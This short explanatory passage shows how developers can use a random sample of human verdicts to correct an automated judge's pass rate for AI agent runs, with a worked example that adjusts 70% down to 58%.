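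Developers can also use a small number of human verdicts to correct a large number of automated ones, much as the OpenHands study adjusted its ratings. Suppose an automated judge passes 70% of 1,000 runs. People mark a random 100 of the 1,000 runs and pass 60, while the judge passes 72 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate was 12 points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 runs is 58%. The sample must include runs that the judge failed as well as those it passed, or the developer would miss valid work that the judge had rejected.
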